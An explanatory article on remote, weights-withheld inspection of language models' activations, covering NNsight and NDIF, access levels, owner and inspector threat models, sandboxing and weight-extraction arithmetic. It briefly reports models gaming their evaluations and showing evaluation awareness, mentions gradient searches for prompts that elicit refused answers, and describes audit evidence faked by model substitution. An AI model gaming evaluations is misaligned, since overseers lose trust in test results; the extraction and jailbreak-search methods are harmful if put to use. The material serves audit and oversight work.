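# Remote access to a model's activations without handing over its weights

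## Inspecting a model that stays on its owner's machines

Remote access to a model's activations lets an outside inspector study the inner workings of an AI model without receiving a copy of it. The model runs on computers controlled by its owner, usually the company that trained it. The inspector sends in an experiment, such as some texts to feed the model and instructions about which internal numbers to record or change as it runs. The owner's machines run the experiment and return the results. The inspector may be a university researcher, an auditor, a regulator or, in the hardest case, a rival state checking whether the owner is keeping to an agreement.

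A trained model is stored as a file of numbers. Anyone who obtains the file can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the owner cannot recall it, so owners keep the file on their own machines. Inspectors still want to see more than the model's answers, because a model can have properties that don't show in any of the answers they collect.

### One token's path through a transformer

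Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. As an example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 is given the text "The capital of France is". According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), this model has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The example follows the last token, "is", because the model predicts the next token at that position.

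The first step is a lookup. A table holds one row of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the row for "is" becomes the starting vector, $h_0$. Each of the 32 layers then adds two things to that vector. The attention part mixes in material from the tokens up to this point, which is how something about "France" can reach the position of "is". The feed-forward part works on the current position alone, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step for layer $\ell$ as a sum:

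$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

After the last layer the model rescales the vector (the operation LN below) and multiplies it by a large matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Out come about 128,000 scores, known as logits, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_{32}))$$

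If "Paris" gets most of the probability, the model will usually continue with "Paris". It then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the procedure.

The weights are the roughly eight billion numbers in the lookup table, $W_U$ and the matrices inside each layer. Training set their values, and they stay the same whatever the input text. The activations, or hidden states, are the vectors $h_\ell$ that the model computes for a particular text, and they exist only while it runs. For the single token "is", one vector per layer makes 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, which is far more than the one word a user sees but far fewer than the number of weights.

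An inspector can read activations or change them. A common way to read them is with a probe, a small classifier trained on examples to recognise some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations alone. Changing them while the model runs is called an intervention. In *NNsight and NDIF*, the paper behind a widely used tool for remote experiments, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) set three activations in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B to a high value, and the model produced "lie" instead of "truth".

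Computing a gradient also requires a measure of error, called the loss. The usual loss is $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. If the right answer is "Paris" and the model gives it probability 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at probability 0.9 it would be about 0.11. The gradient is the list of slopes $\partial L / \partial w$, one for each weight $w$, and each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly computes these slopes and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning does the same on a smaller, chosen set of texts. An inspector can also compute slopes with respect to the input instead of the weights, to find which change to a prompt would push the model hardest towards, for example, an answer it normally refuses to give.

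### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities of the output tokens. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it.

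They also describe an arrangement that they name "de facto white-box" access, in which the inspector can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. This is remote execution in its fullest form. Condensed, their comparison of what each level permits looks like this, with token probabilities standing in for grey-box access generally:

| What the inspector wants to do | Black-box | Grey-box | Remote execution | Weights in hand |
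|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put test questions, try to trick the model by hand | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Search for harmful prompts using token probabilities | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Search for harmful prompts using gradients | no | no | yes | yes |
| Study or alter activations | no | no | yes | yes |
| Fine-tune the model | no | no | yes | yes |
| Copy the weights | no | no | no | yes |

Papers differ on where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. Casper and colleagues class even de facto white-box access as a very light grey, since the inspector never holds the weights. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) class looking at activations as grey-box access and changing them as white-box access. For an inspector, the larger step is from the model's output to its hidden layers, so it is simplest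 to count any access to activations, gradients or weights as white-box and to treat custody of the weights as a separate matter. Under this definition, remote execution gives an inspector white-box access while the owner keeps custody of the weights.

Is the inside worth the trouble? Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers differently once a user has mentioned being conservative or liberal. With outputs only, the auditor can collect conversations and look for a difference, and finding none proves little, because there are always more conversations to try. If no classifier could tell from the activations which kind of user the model was dealing with, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers in this way. (The evidence is only as good as the classifier.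 A weak probe can miss information that is there.)

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by contrast, treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs and asks when anything stronger is necessary. Black-box tests carry less risk of leaks, they work on any kind of model, and their results, according to the paper, are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee holds only if the auditor's queries reach the same system that everyone else uses. An owner who recognises the auditor's account or the test questions can send those queries to a different system. Distrust of the owner is therefore a problem at every level of access, though it is worse when the evidence consists of numbers that ordinary users never see.

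### How the idea arose

AI groups had treated sharing their work as a decision about which information to publish. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that this works badly for models, because anyone who knows enough to use a model well also knows enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers, for example, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would say offensive things, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had the whole chatbot, and the others got nothing out of it. Shevlane proposed that developers keep the model file and let people use the model only in limited ways. OpenAI already did something like this with GPT-3, which customers could reach only through the company's interface.

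Most of Shevlane's chapter is about ordinary use, but a short passage covers inspection. A researcher uploads a program to analyze the model, and the developer runs it and sends back the results. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for a wider audience, Shevlane compared this with privacy-preserving research on health data. He did not say how much such a program could report about the model's internals before someone could use the results to rebuild the model.

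For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access researchers needed. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour, 14 used models built by the researchers or their employer, nine used openly available models, two mixed several kinds of access, and none relied on a commercial interface alone. Bucknall and Trager proposed dedicated "research APIs" (an API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another). They also noted that an inspector doesn't need to see all the data an experiment uses. An inspector can train a probe on activations without seeing their values, or switch off part of a model without knowing what that part had computed.

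Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about how well remote access to activations could protect a model's details. One thought researchers could map where things happen in a model without ever learning its weights. Another expected any such interface to reveal a good deal about the model's architecture. Bucknall and Trager's recommended core features included token probabilities, fine-tuning and stable versions, but not access to activations. Their interviewees thought interpretability was too young to support confident claims about safety.

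Casper and colleagues made the same argument more strongly a few months later, specifically for audits. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had used black-box access and limited documentation. One scheme they discuss gives auditors a mock model to inspect freely. The auditors write their tests on the mock, then submit them to run on the real model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite all three proposals in describing the need they built their own system to meet.

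### What the owner fears

Keeping the file at home does not by itself keep the weights secret. Most of the work inside a layer is multiplication by a matrix, $y = Wx$. Suppose the interface lets an inspector record both the vector that goes in and the vector that comes out. Every token then yields one such pair. Take 4,096 tokens whose input vectors are linearly independent, set the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$ and the outputs as the columns of $Y$, and the weights follow by school algebra:

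$$W = Y X^{-1}$$

A text of about 3,000 words supplies that many tokens. Real interfaces might round the numbers or limit the queries, but the principle explains why Casper and colleagues say that withholding the weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for security. An inspector would learn almost nothing of commercial value from a few weights, but could recover a whole matrix by recording the wrong pair of activations often enough.

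Charnock and colleagues point out that even grey-box access can reveal the length of a model's hidden vectors, through the token probabilities. Every set of 128,000 scores is $W_U$ times a vector of only 4,096 numbers, so however many sets an inspector collects, they vary in at most 4,096 independent directions, and counting the directions gives the length. An evaluator may also learn how to get round a model's safeguards, or carry know-how from one company to its competitor. Charnock and colleagues think that technical and legal measures can probably contain these risks. Security specialists are still working on the problem. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a project of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has a taskforce on what could go wrong when outsiders get access.

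### What the inspector fears

A remote inspector receives numbers over a network. The model may have computed the 131,072 numbers for the token "is", or the owner may have made them up, and a single vector looks much the same either way. An owner has a motive to cheat if a product launch or treaty compliance depends on the result.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits on four levels by how much the auditors must take on the company's word. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. The best current audits are at the lowest level, so auditors today assume that the company is not staging the evidence.

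"Are the results false?" is too blunt a question to be of much use, because results can mislead in quite different ways. It helps to ask three things separately:

1. Did one real network compute these results?
2. Is that network the model the owner declared?
3. Is the declared model the one the owner actually uses, or regards as its strongest?

Suppose an owner declares a model A, with the dimensions of the Llama model above, and an inspector wants to use a probe to find out whether A contains knowledge of how to break into computer networks. The owner could cheat crudely by returning A's answers with activations from some harmless text. The final vector, put through $W_U$, would then not give the probabilities that the owner reported, so checking whether the results could all have come from one network might catch the cheat.

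A more careful owner makes a copy of A, fine-tunes it until the knowledge no longer shows, and runs this copy, B, on the inspector's texts. B has the same 32 layers and the same vector length, and it may answer much as A does on everyday subjects. Because B computed all the results, each layer's vector follows from the one before it and the last vector gives the reported probabilities, but the inspector has learned about B instead of A.

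Suppose the owner honestly runs A, so the results come from a real network and it is the declared one. The company's own engineers could still be working every day with a stronger model, C, that nobody outside the company has heard of. The inspector's findings about A would be true but would not apply to C.

There can be doubt about which model is answering even when no one is cheating. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who published an explanation attributing a model's behaviour to a particular training method, then heard from several credible sources that the developer had not used that method on the model. Their interviewees asked, among other things, to know which model they were talking to. The declared model can also differ from the one in use for innocent reasons. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much in the last weeks before release that the evaluators'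 version no longer resembles the public one. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the systems a company uses internally as well, because a model can do harm without ever going on sale.

The three questions call for different kinds of evidence. An inspector can partly check whether one network produced the results by doing arithmetic on them. To tie the results to the declared model, the inspector needs something fixed to compare them against. One option is a commitment, a short value computed from the weights that the owner hands over in advance and cannot later match to other weights. Another is a reference copy of the model on hardware the inspector trusts. No calculation on A's activations will reveal that C exists, so to find C the inspector has to look at the owner's other computers, records and staff.

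## How NNsight and NDIF run an experiment on a remote model

Academics who wanted to study the largest open models could download the weights, but few had computers that could run them, so a group at Northeastern University in Boston built NNsight and NDIF. NNsight is a Python library for writing experiments on a model's internals. NDIF (National Deep Inference Fabric) is a service with funding from the US National Science Foundation that keeps large models loaded and runs those experiments on them. The group presented both at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

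### A survey of 184 papers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues began by measuring how far research on model internals lagged behind the most capable models. They took the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability and dropped those published before 2019 and those without experiments on open transformer models, which left 184 papers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model it covered and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects, where guessing earns about 25%.

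Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%. The gap in size also widened. In 2019 and 2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

Hardware is one plausible reason researchers choose small models. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to hold its weights, so it has to be split across many GPUs on several machines, and the researcher has to rewrite the experiment to suit the split model. But small models are also quicker to work with, and many questions don't need a large one, so a count of papers can't show why researchers chose small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say only that engineering barriers "may" be part of the cause.

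### Writing the request

Their worked example is the edit to Llama 3.1 8B that turns "truth" into "lie". The prompt is "The truth is the", and the program, slightly condensed, looks like this:

```
model = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
matrix = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    matrix.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
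```

The first line fetches the model's tokenizer and a skeleton of the network. The skeleton lists the shape and number format of every matrix but contains none of the weights. The next line picks out one matrix in layer 16, which is the seventeenth layer because Python counts from zero. The feed-forward part of a layer stretches the vector of 4,096 numbers into a longer one, transforms it, and then shrinks it back, and `down_proj` is the matrix that does the shrinking. Its input is the longer vector, which is how there can be a neuron number 8,929. (A neuron here is one entry of that vector.)

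The indented block, which NNsight's developers call the tracing context, is the experiment. The `-1` means the last token of the prompt, so the program sets three neurons to 10 only at that position. The final line requests the model's output.

While Python works through the block, NNsight records each operation without running it. `matrix.input` is a placeholder for a vector that the model will compute later, and any operation on a placeholder returns another placeholder for the result. NNsight can record all 217 of the basic operations in PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks, so researchers can write experiments much as they would on their own machines. Since the skeleton includes the shapes, NNsight can also do a dry run with empty tensors and catch a mistake, such as multiplying by a matrix of the wrong size, before sending anything to the server.

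Execution starts when the program leaves the block. The job goes to NDIF if `remote=True` is set; otherwise the same code runs on the researcher's own computer, which must have the weights.

### The intervention graph

The recorded operations form a graph, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph. They first write the model's own computation as a graph $C = (V, A, E)$. $V$ is the set of values the model computes, $A$ is the set of operations that turn some values into others, and $E$ is the set of arrows, each joining a value to an operation or an operation to a value.

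The researcher's edit is a second, much smaller graph, $C' = (V', A', E')$. Two kinds of arrow join it to the model:

$$\text{getters } \mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A' \qquad\qquad \text{setters } \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

A getter carries a value from the model into one of the researcher's operations, and a setter carries a value from the researcher's side back into one of the model's operations. In the example, a getter takes the long vector about to enter `down_proj`, and the researcher's operation overwrites three of its entries. A setter then passes the altered vector to the multiplication by `down_proj`, and the model continues as if it had computed that vector itself.

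Some edits make no sense. Suppose a researcher tries to set a vector in layer 16 using the output of layer 20. Layer 20 depends on layer 16, so neither value could come first. To rule this out, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues require that for every getter $(v_i, a'_j)$ and setter $(v'_k, a_l)$ there is no path along the arrows from $a_l$ to $v_i$, and none from $v'_k$ to $a'_j$. Without such a path, the calculation can't loop back:

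$$a_l \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow v_i \rightarrow a'_j \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow v'_k \rightarrow a_l$$

The rule has to apply to each edit separately, because the example also reads the model's final output, which is computed after the change. A researcher who wants to feed a late layer's output into an early layer can run the model twice. NNsight has a "session" for this, which sends several runs as one request and lets a later run use values from an earlier one without first returning them to the researcher's machine.

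### From the laptop to the server and back

NNsight writes the graph out as JSON, a common text format for structured data. The file can be very small because it contains the prompt and a list of operations but no weights or activations. A researcher can store it and run it again later. Later versions of NNsight send the researcher's Python code instead, which raises its own security questions.

NDIF's front-end server receives the file and queues it for the requested model. Llama 3.1 8B fits on a single GPU, but the 405-billion-parameter version takes about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so NDIF splits the matrices in every layer across all the GPUs. The first GPU group, or shard, receives the request and copies it to the others, so every shard has the whole experiment but only its own part of the model.

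An edit usually needs the complete vector, which could be split across shards, with neuron 394 on one and neuron 8,929 on another. When the run reaches a point where the experiment reads or edits activations, NDIF gathers the pieces into one full vector, applies the researcher's operations and divides the result up again before the model continues. At the end, the first shard collects the results and stores them, the server notifies the researcher's computer, and NNsight downloads them.

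NDIF returns only the values marked with `.save()`. To free memory, it deletes every other value as soon as no remaining operation needs it. In the example, the researcher saves the model's whole output, which includes about 128,000 scores for each position in the prompt, and finds the top-scoring token on their own computer. If that last step ran inside the block, NDIF would only have to return a single number.

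The weights and all the unsaved activations stay on the server, while the researcher has the model's skeleton, the tokenizer and whatever they chose to save. However, NDIF lets users save any activation, and even gives them copies of the weights to work on, because anyone can download these models. A company with a secret model would have to add restrictions that NDIF has had no reason to impose, such as limits on recording both the input and the output of a matrix.

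### Activation patching

Setting neurons to 10 shows that they can change an answer, but 10 is an arbitrary value. In activation patching, the researcher instead copies an activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another, then checks whether the answer shifts toward the one the first prompt would produce.

In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the model runs on two prompts at once, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". After the sixth layer, the program replaces the vector at the last token of "Louvre" with the vector at the last token of "Colosseum". The model then completes the Louvre sentence with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The program changed only this one vector, so the vector must carry enough information to determine the city.

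A researcher can repeat the swap at every layer and token to map where in the model a piece of information affects the answer. The map applies only to the prompts tested, and a swap that changes nothing doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Patching is still much better than probing as evidence that the model uses what a vector contains, because a probe can pick up information that plays no part in the answer.

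### Is remote execution faster?

To measure speed, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran activation patching on 32 prompts from the Indirect Object Identification dataset. The prompts are sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bottle to", where the correct next word is "Anna". They used Meta's open OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the experiment with NNsight directly on a machine with four H100 GPUs, and also sent it to an NDIF server.

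The table gives a selection of their mean times in seconds. The totals are simple additions.

| OPT model | Directly on the machine: load model + patch | Through NDIF: set up + patch |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 + 0.02 = 0.66 | 0.15 + 0.54 = 0.69 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 + 0.07 = 1.31 | 0.41 + 0.63 = 1.04 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 + 0.12 = 1.99 | 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 + 0.43 = 6.40 | 0.37 + 0.77 = 1.14 |
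| 66 billion | 23.70 + 1.89 = 25.59 | 0.42 + 2.74 = 3.16 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that remote runs are faster for models with 3 billion or more parameters. By these totals, NDIF was already faster at 1.3 billion, although its set-up times varied a lot at that size.

NDIF saves time only because the user doesn't have to load the weights. The patching itself was about 0.3 to 0.9 seconds slower through NDIF at every model size, because the request and results have to cross a network. Someone with four H100s who loaded the 66-billion-parameter model once and kept patching would overtake NDIF after about 28 batches. Most academics don't have four H100s, so without NDIF they couldn't run the experiment.

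Sharing a model can also mean longer waits. In another test, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 users who each requested the output of one random layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The median waiting time rose roughly linearly with the number of users because the server processed the requests one at a time.

They also compared NDIF with Petals, an earlier system in which volunteers each hold some of a model's layers and pass the hidden states between their computers. Petals can't run a researcher's edits on the volunteers' machines, so it has to send the hidden states to the researcher, who changes them and sends them back. The test used private copies of both systems on a server with one GPU, over a network that carried about 60 megabytes per second. The two systems took about the same time to process text without edits. NDIF was much faster for activation patching because it swapped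 the activations and computed the scores on the server, then returned only the scores.

By a rough calculation, one layer's hidden states for 32 prompts of 20 tokens each come to about 5 megabytes in a model as wide as Llama 3.1 8B. Moving them to the researcher and back takes nearly 0.2 seconds at that network speed. A full map of 32 layers and 20 positions needs 640 swaps, so the transfers alone would take almost two minutes. A faster network would reduce this delay, but every Petals volunteer would still hold part of the model, which is a bigger problem for an owner who wants to keep the weights private.

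### What NDIF offers now

NDIF's front page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, features Llama-3.1-405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF also hosts smaller Llama 3.1 models and DeepSeek-R1 models. Users can request others, including checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and is open only to education and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Access is free for them. A web application called Workbench lets people run experiments without writing code.

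Anyone outside those limits can run NDIF's server on their own hardware, because NDIF publishes it as an installable package. A single setting in NNsight selects which server to use. This matters more for inspection than the list of hosted models, because a model's owner could run the same server in its own building.

A group in Germany has built its own version of NDIF for academic use. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences that ran from May to June 2025. The pilot used eight GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each and included 16 researchers from seven countries, chosen from 29 applicants. By late June, the server had handled more than 700 requests on its busiest day.

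The pilot ran into ordinary problems. Two models couldn't share a GPU, so GPT-2, whose weights take up less than a gigabyte, took up a whole 48-gigabyte card. A 70-billion-parameter model needed five cards, and models spread over several cards sometimes crashed. The team also tried the software on a university supercomputer in Erlangen, which didn't allow the administrator rights that NDIF's usual set-up needs. It also limited how long each job could run, which is awkward for a service that should always be on.

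Users could reach the 70-billion-parameter model but spent most of their time on GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model. This is weak evidence that a lack of hardware wasn't the only thing keeping researchers on small models, because there were only 16 users over six weeks and the crashes may have discouraged them from using the larger model.

They also complained that downloading activations sometimes took up to 30 minutes. In principle they could have avoided much of this by doing the analysis on the server, but having that option isn't enough if downloading everything is still easier. They asked for ready-made functions that would do several steps in one job, such as picking out the strongest activations and then training a probe on them.

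### Reading a model spread over many GPUs

NDIF's early queue handled requests one at a time, and the usual research code for running models is also slow. Companies and laboratories that serve many users at once tend to use specialised software such as vLLM, an open-source engine that runs tokens from different requests through the model together. In December 2025, NDIF released a rebuilt connection between NNsight and vLLM that also works on models split across several GPUs.

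Grouping requests makes inspection harder, because a change meant for one request must not affect the others in its group. *vLLM-Lens*, a post by the developers of a competing tool whose code is on a British government GitHub account, describes one solution. The tool looks up which rows of the combined data belong to a given request and reads or edits only those. The developers used it to run three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations in Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on four machines.

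In its developers' tests, vLLM-Lens was also 10.6 times faster than NNsight's vLLM version at extracting activations from a 30-billion-parameter model. They ran the comparison on the same computer cluster on which they had tuned vLLM-Lens, and they did not include NNsight's remote service. In a provisional test, a forthcoming version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens's speed on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. NNsight can do far more kinds of experiment, since vLLM-Lens reads and edits only the main hidden state that passes from layer to layer. It may be more useful for an owner to know that vLLM-Lens slowed the engine by only about 20%. If reading activations slows the engine that little, an owner could let an inspector examine the model on the same kind of system that serves its customers.

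The developers want such large models because an inspector who studies only small models can miss behaviour that larger ones show. This is also relevant to the survey of 184 papers. The developers cite 2026 work that found GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, gaming its evaluations and Kimi K2.5 showing awareness of being evaluated, while smaller models did neither.

In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) describe a faster way to run the logit lens. This technique takes a hidden state from the middle of the model and applies the model's final step, which uses the matrix $W_U$, to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. The earlier tool they compared against ran the model again for every layer, while their method stores the hidden states during a single run and converts them all at the end. For 500 tokens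 from Llama 3.1 8B on four GPUs, their method took 20 seconds and their own reconstruction of the earlier tool took 833.

They support models of up to 70 billion parameters, but the caption on their table of average speeds by model still contains a drafting note about replacing dummy values, so those speeds need confirmation. Their calculation of storage doesn't depend on the timings. A 70-billion-parameter Llama has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so recording one vector per layer for a 1,500-token answer gives

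$$1{,}500 \times 80 \times 8{,}192 \approx 980 \text{ million numbers},$$

or about 2 gigabytes. An inspector with a few thousand such answers would have several terabytes to download, which is another good reason to run the analysis next to the model.

The plain logit lens can be inaccurate for early layers, because their vectors aren't yet in the form the final step is built to decode. Researchers can train a small correction for each place they want to read. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues trained 482 of these for Llama 3.3 70B, six per layer and two extra. A full matrix for each would need about 32 billion numbers, nearly half as many as the model has. Restricting each correction to a simpler form reduced the total to about half a billion.

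Pettyjohn and colleagues read activations at many places in the model and found that the part where a behaviour shows most clearly isn't always the part where a change has the most effect. An inspector who can read activations but not edit them could therefore find the clearest signal and still not know what drives the behaviour. They also tried their method on Llama-3.1-405B for eight training steps, which is enough to show that training can run at this size, but not that the finished lenses would be any good.

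### Open weights and a trusted operator

All of these experiments used models whose weights anyone can download. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call NDIF's lack of access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude a key limitation. They argue that companies could adopt NDIF's design and still keep their weights secret, and encourage them to do so.

In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024), who leads the project, suggested a network of several hosts. Some would add technical protection for closed models, and others would be third parties with no stake in the business of either the model's owner or its users. To prevent theft, a host would limit how much data users could download. Researchers who analyse activations on the server need to download very little, so the limit could be low enough that stealing a large model would take the combined download allowance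 of all users for months or years. The half-hour downloads at Ansbach suggest that researchers would first have to start downloading less.

A closed developer can run this sort of system. Anthropic had one called Garçon for its own staff by 2021, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues. Each researcher could attach any code to a model on a remote cluster, and for safety each needed a separate copy of the model. But NDIF still describes the access that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give outsiders as black-box only, and the models it names as its own offerings are all open.

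NDIF's users also have to trust that the server made the edit they asked for and returned the real results. This matters little for academic work, because NDIF has nothing to gain from faking activations, and a user who doubts a result can download Llama 3.1 8B, run the same experiment locally and compare. If a company ran the same software on a secret model, the inspector would have no copy to check the results against.

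## Fixed operations or the inspector's own code

A company that put a secret model behind a server like NDIF's would be running an inspector's program alongside the model's weights. How much harm the program could do depends partly on whether the server accepts only predefined operations or runs any code the inspector writes. NNsight started with predefined operations and now runs users' code, an approach that suits open models better than secret ones.

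### Garçon

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool that Anthropic's interpretability researchers built for themselves. A researcher starts a server by giving it a name and the location of a stored model. The researcher can then attach a Python function at named points in the model. When the run reaches one of these points, the server passes the function the current vector and a small storage area. If the function returns a new vector, the model continues with that one; otherwise it keeps the original.

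The function can do anything Python can do, including storing data from one text to the next. Elhage and colleagues used this to find which tokens each neuron responds to most strongly. The function keeps a top-ten list for every neuron and updates it as up to millions of texts pass through the model. In a layer with 28,672 neurons, a million tokens produce about 57 gigabytes of activations at two bytes per number, while the finished lists take up 2 or 3 megabytes. Elhage and colleagues say that sending all the activations back to the researcher would slow such jobs by orders of magnitude.

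Garçon sends the functions with cloudpickle, a library that packs up Python code, including functions just typed into a notebook, so another computer can unpack and run it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say each user needed a separate copy of the model because the functions could contain any code. Elhage and colleagues, however, say several people could share a server because it kept each connection's saved data separate. These accounts may be compatible. Separate storage stops colleagues from accidentally mixing up their results, but it wouldn't stop a malicious function from reading someone else's data or altering the model.

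Anthropic had little reason to worry about hostile functions, because Garçon's users already had access to the weights, which an outside inspector is not supposed to get. They could fetch any weight matrix by name with a single command or download the weights directly from storage.

### A list of permitted operations

With NNsight's original intervention graph, the server receives a description of tensor operations and runs them with its own code. A request can't open a file or contact another computer unless a permitted operation does that.

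The list of permitted operations is still long enough for serious work. Besides basic tensor operations, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues mention training loops, gradients, changes to weights and custom forms of attention. An inspector could train a probe entirely on the server by repeatedly collecting activations, measuring the probe's errors and adjusting it, and then save only the finished probe. The inspector can also define custom metrics, such as the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, as long as they use only permitted operations.

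An ordinary Python `if` can't branch on a value the model computes, because that value doesn't exist yet when NNsight records the code for a graph. The graph therefore needs its own operation for every kind of choice it supports.

An owner can review the permitted operations once and have a program check each request. The program can trace each saved value back through the request's graph and refuse, for example, any graph that saves both the input and the output of the same matrix. The owner still has to trust the software that reads the graphs, because a bug in it could let a carefully made request do something that isn't on the list. A valid request can also crash the server by requiring too large a tensor.

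Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' safety measures mainly protect NDIF's users from one another. An edit doesn't permanently change the shared model, and a user who works with the weights gets a copy of them. This keeps one experiment from spoiling the next, but it doesn't keep the weights secret, because the copy contains the same values as the original.

### Back to ordinary Python

NNsight's current design is much closer to Garçon's. In version 0.8.4, from November 2026, users write "ordinary Python" that works on the model's internal values, including loops over the steps of a reply. The code gets the actual vector when the model computes it, instead of a placeholder. NDIF likewise says its server "runs user-submitted intervention code".

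The form in which the code is sent is less clear. NDIF's development notes from January 2026 suggest that requests now contain the source code of the user's functions, packed with cloudpickle, and that the previous version sent compiled code. Source code would be easier for the model's owner to review.

NDIF's server software has weak protections by default. In version 0.1.3, a server without user accounts trusts every request unless the sender marks it as untrusted. A trusted request runs in the same process that holds the model's weights, and it may load a model that comes with its own code. NDIF intends this default for people who run a server for themselves, and tells them to set up authentication before anyone else can reach it.

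The software can run each untrusted request in a fresh process, so that the inspector's code has its own memory. NDIF's development set-up turns this on, but the ready-made image and an ordinary installation leave it off. NDIF warns that this is "process separation, not a security boundary". Two processes on one machine can still share files, a network connection and a GPU, and the owner has to close off each separately. These settings are for self-hosted servers, and the public NDIF service may use stricter ones.

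It is difficult to make Python safe by removing its dangerous parts, because its objects are connected. From an empty list, a program can reach the list's class, then the parent of that class, and from there the other classes loaded in memory, some of which may be able to open files. According to the Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python*, the language once had two modules for running untrusted code, but its developers removed them in version 2.3 because people had found ways around them. An owner who accepts Python should therefore assume that the code can do anything its process can do, and restrict the process from outside.

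| | Garçon | NNsight's original graph | Current NNsight and NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspector sends | Python functions | a list of tensor operations | Python code |
| Loops and decisions | any | those the graph provides for | any |
| Training a probe on the server | yes | yes | yes |
| Custom metrics | any | any built from permitted operations | any |
| What the owner reviews | the code, or the people sending it | the operations once, then each graph by program | the code, or the people sending it |
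| What the owner isolates | the whole server | the software that reads and runs graphs | the process running the code, with its files and network |

### Copying a matrix with permitted operations

Even if the owner chooses the graph, finds no bugs in it and switches off direct weight reads, the inspector can still copy the weights.

Take a 70-billion-parameter model with vectors of 8,192 numbers and feed-forward parts that stretch them to 28,672. One of the matrices that does the stretching, $W$, has 28,672 rows and 8,192 columns. An inspector can solve for it in the same way as for the smaller matrix earlier, this time from 8,192 pairs of an input $x$ and an output $y = Wx$. At two bytes a number, the download and the matrix compare like this:

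$$\text{pairs: } 8{,}192 \times (8{,}192 + 28{,}672) \times 2 \approx 604 \text{ MB}$$

$$\text{matrix: } 8{,}192 \times 28{,}672 \times 2 \approx 470 \text{ MB}$$

So the inspector downloads about 1.3 bytes for every byte of secret weights. In practice a thief would need somewhat more, because the server rounds its numbers and solving for $W$ can magnify the errors. The thief would collect extra pairs and look for the matrix that fits them best.

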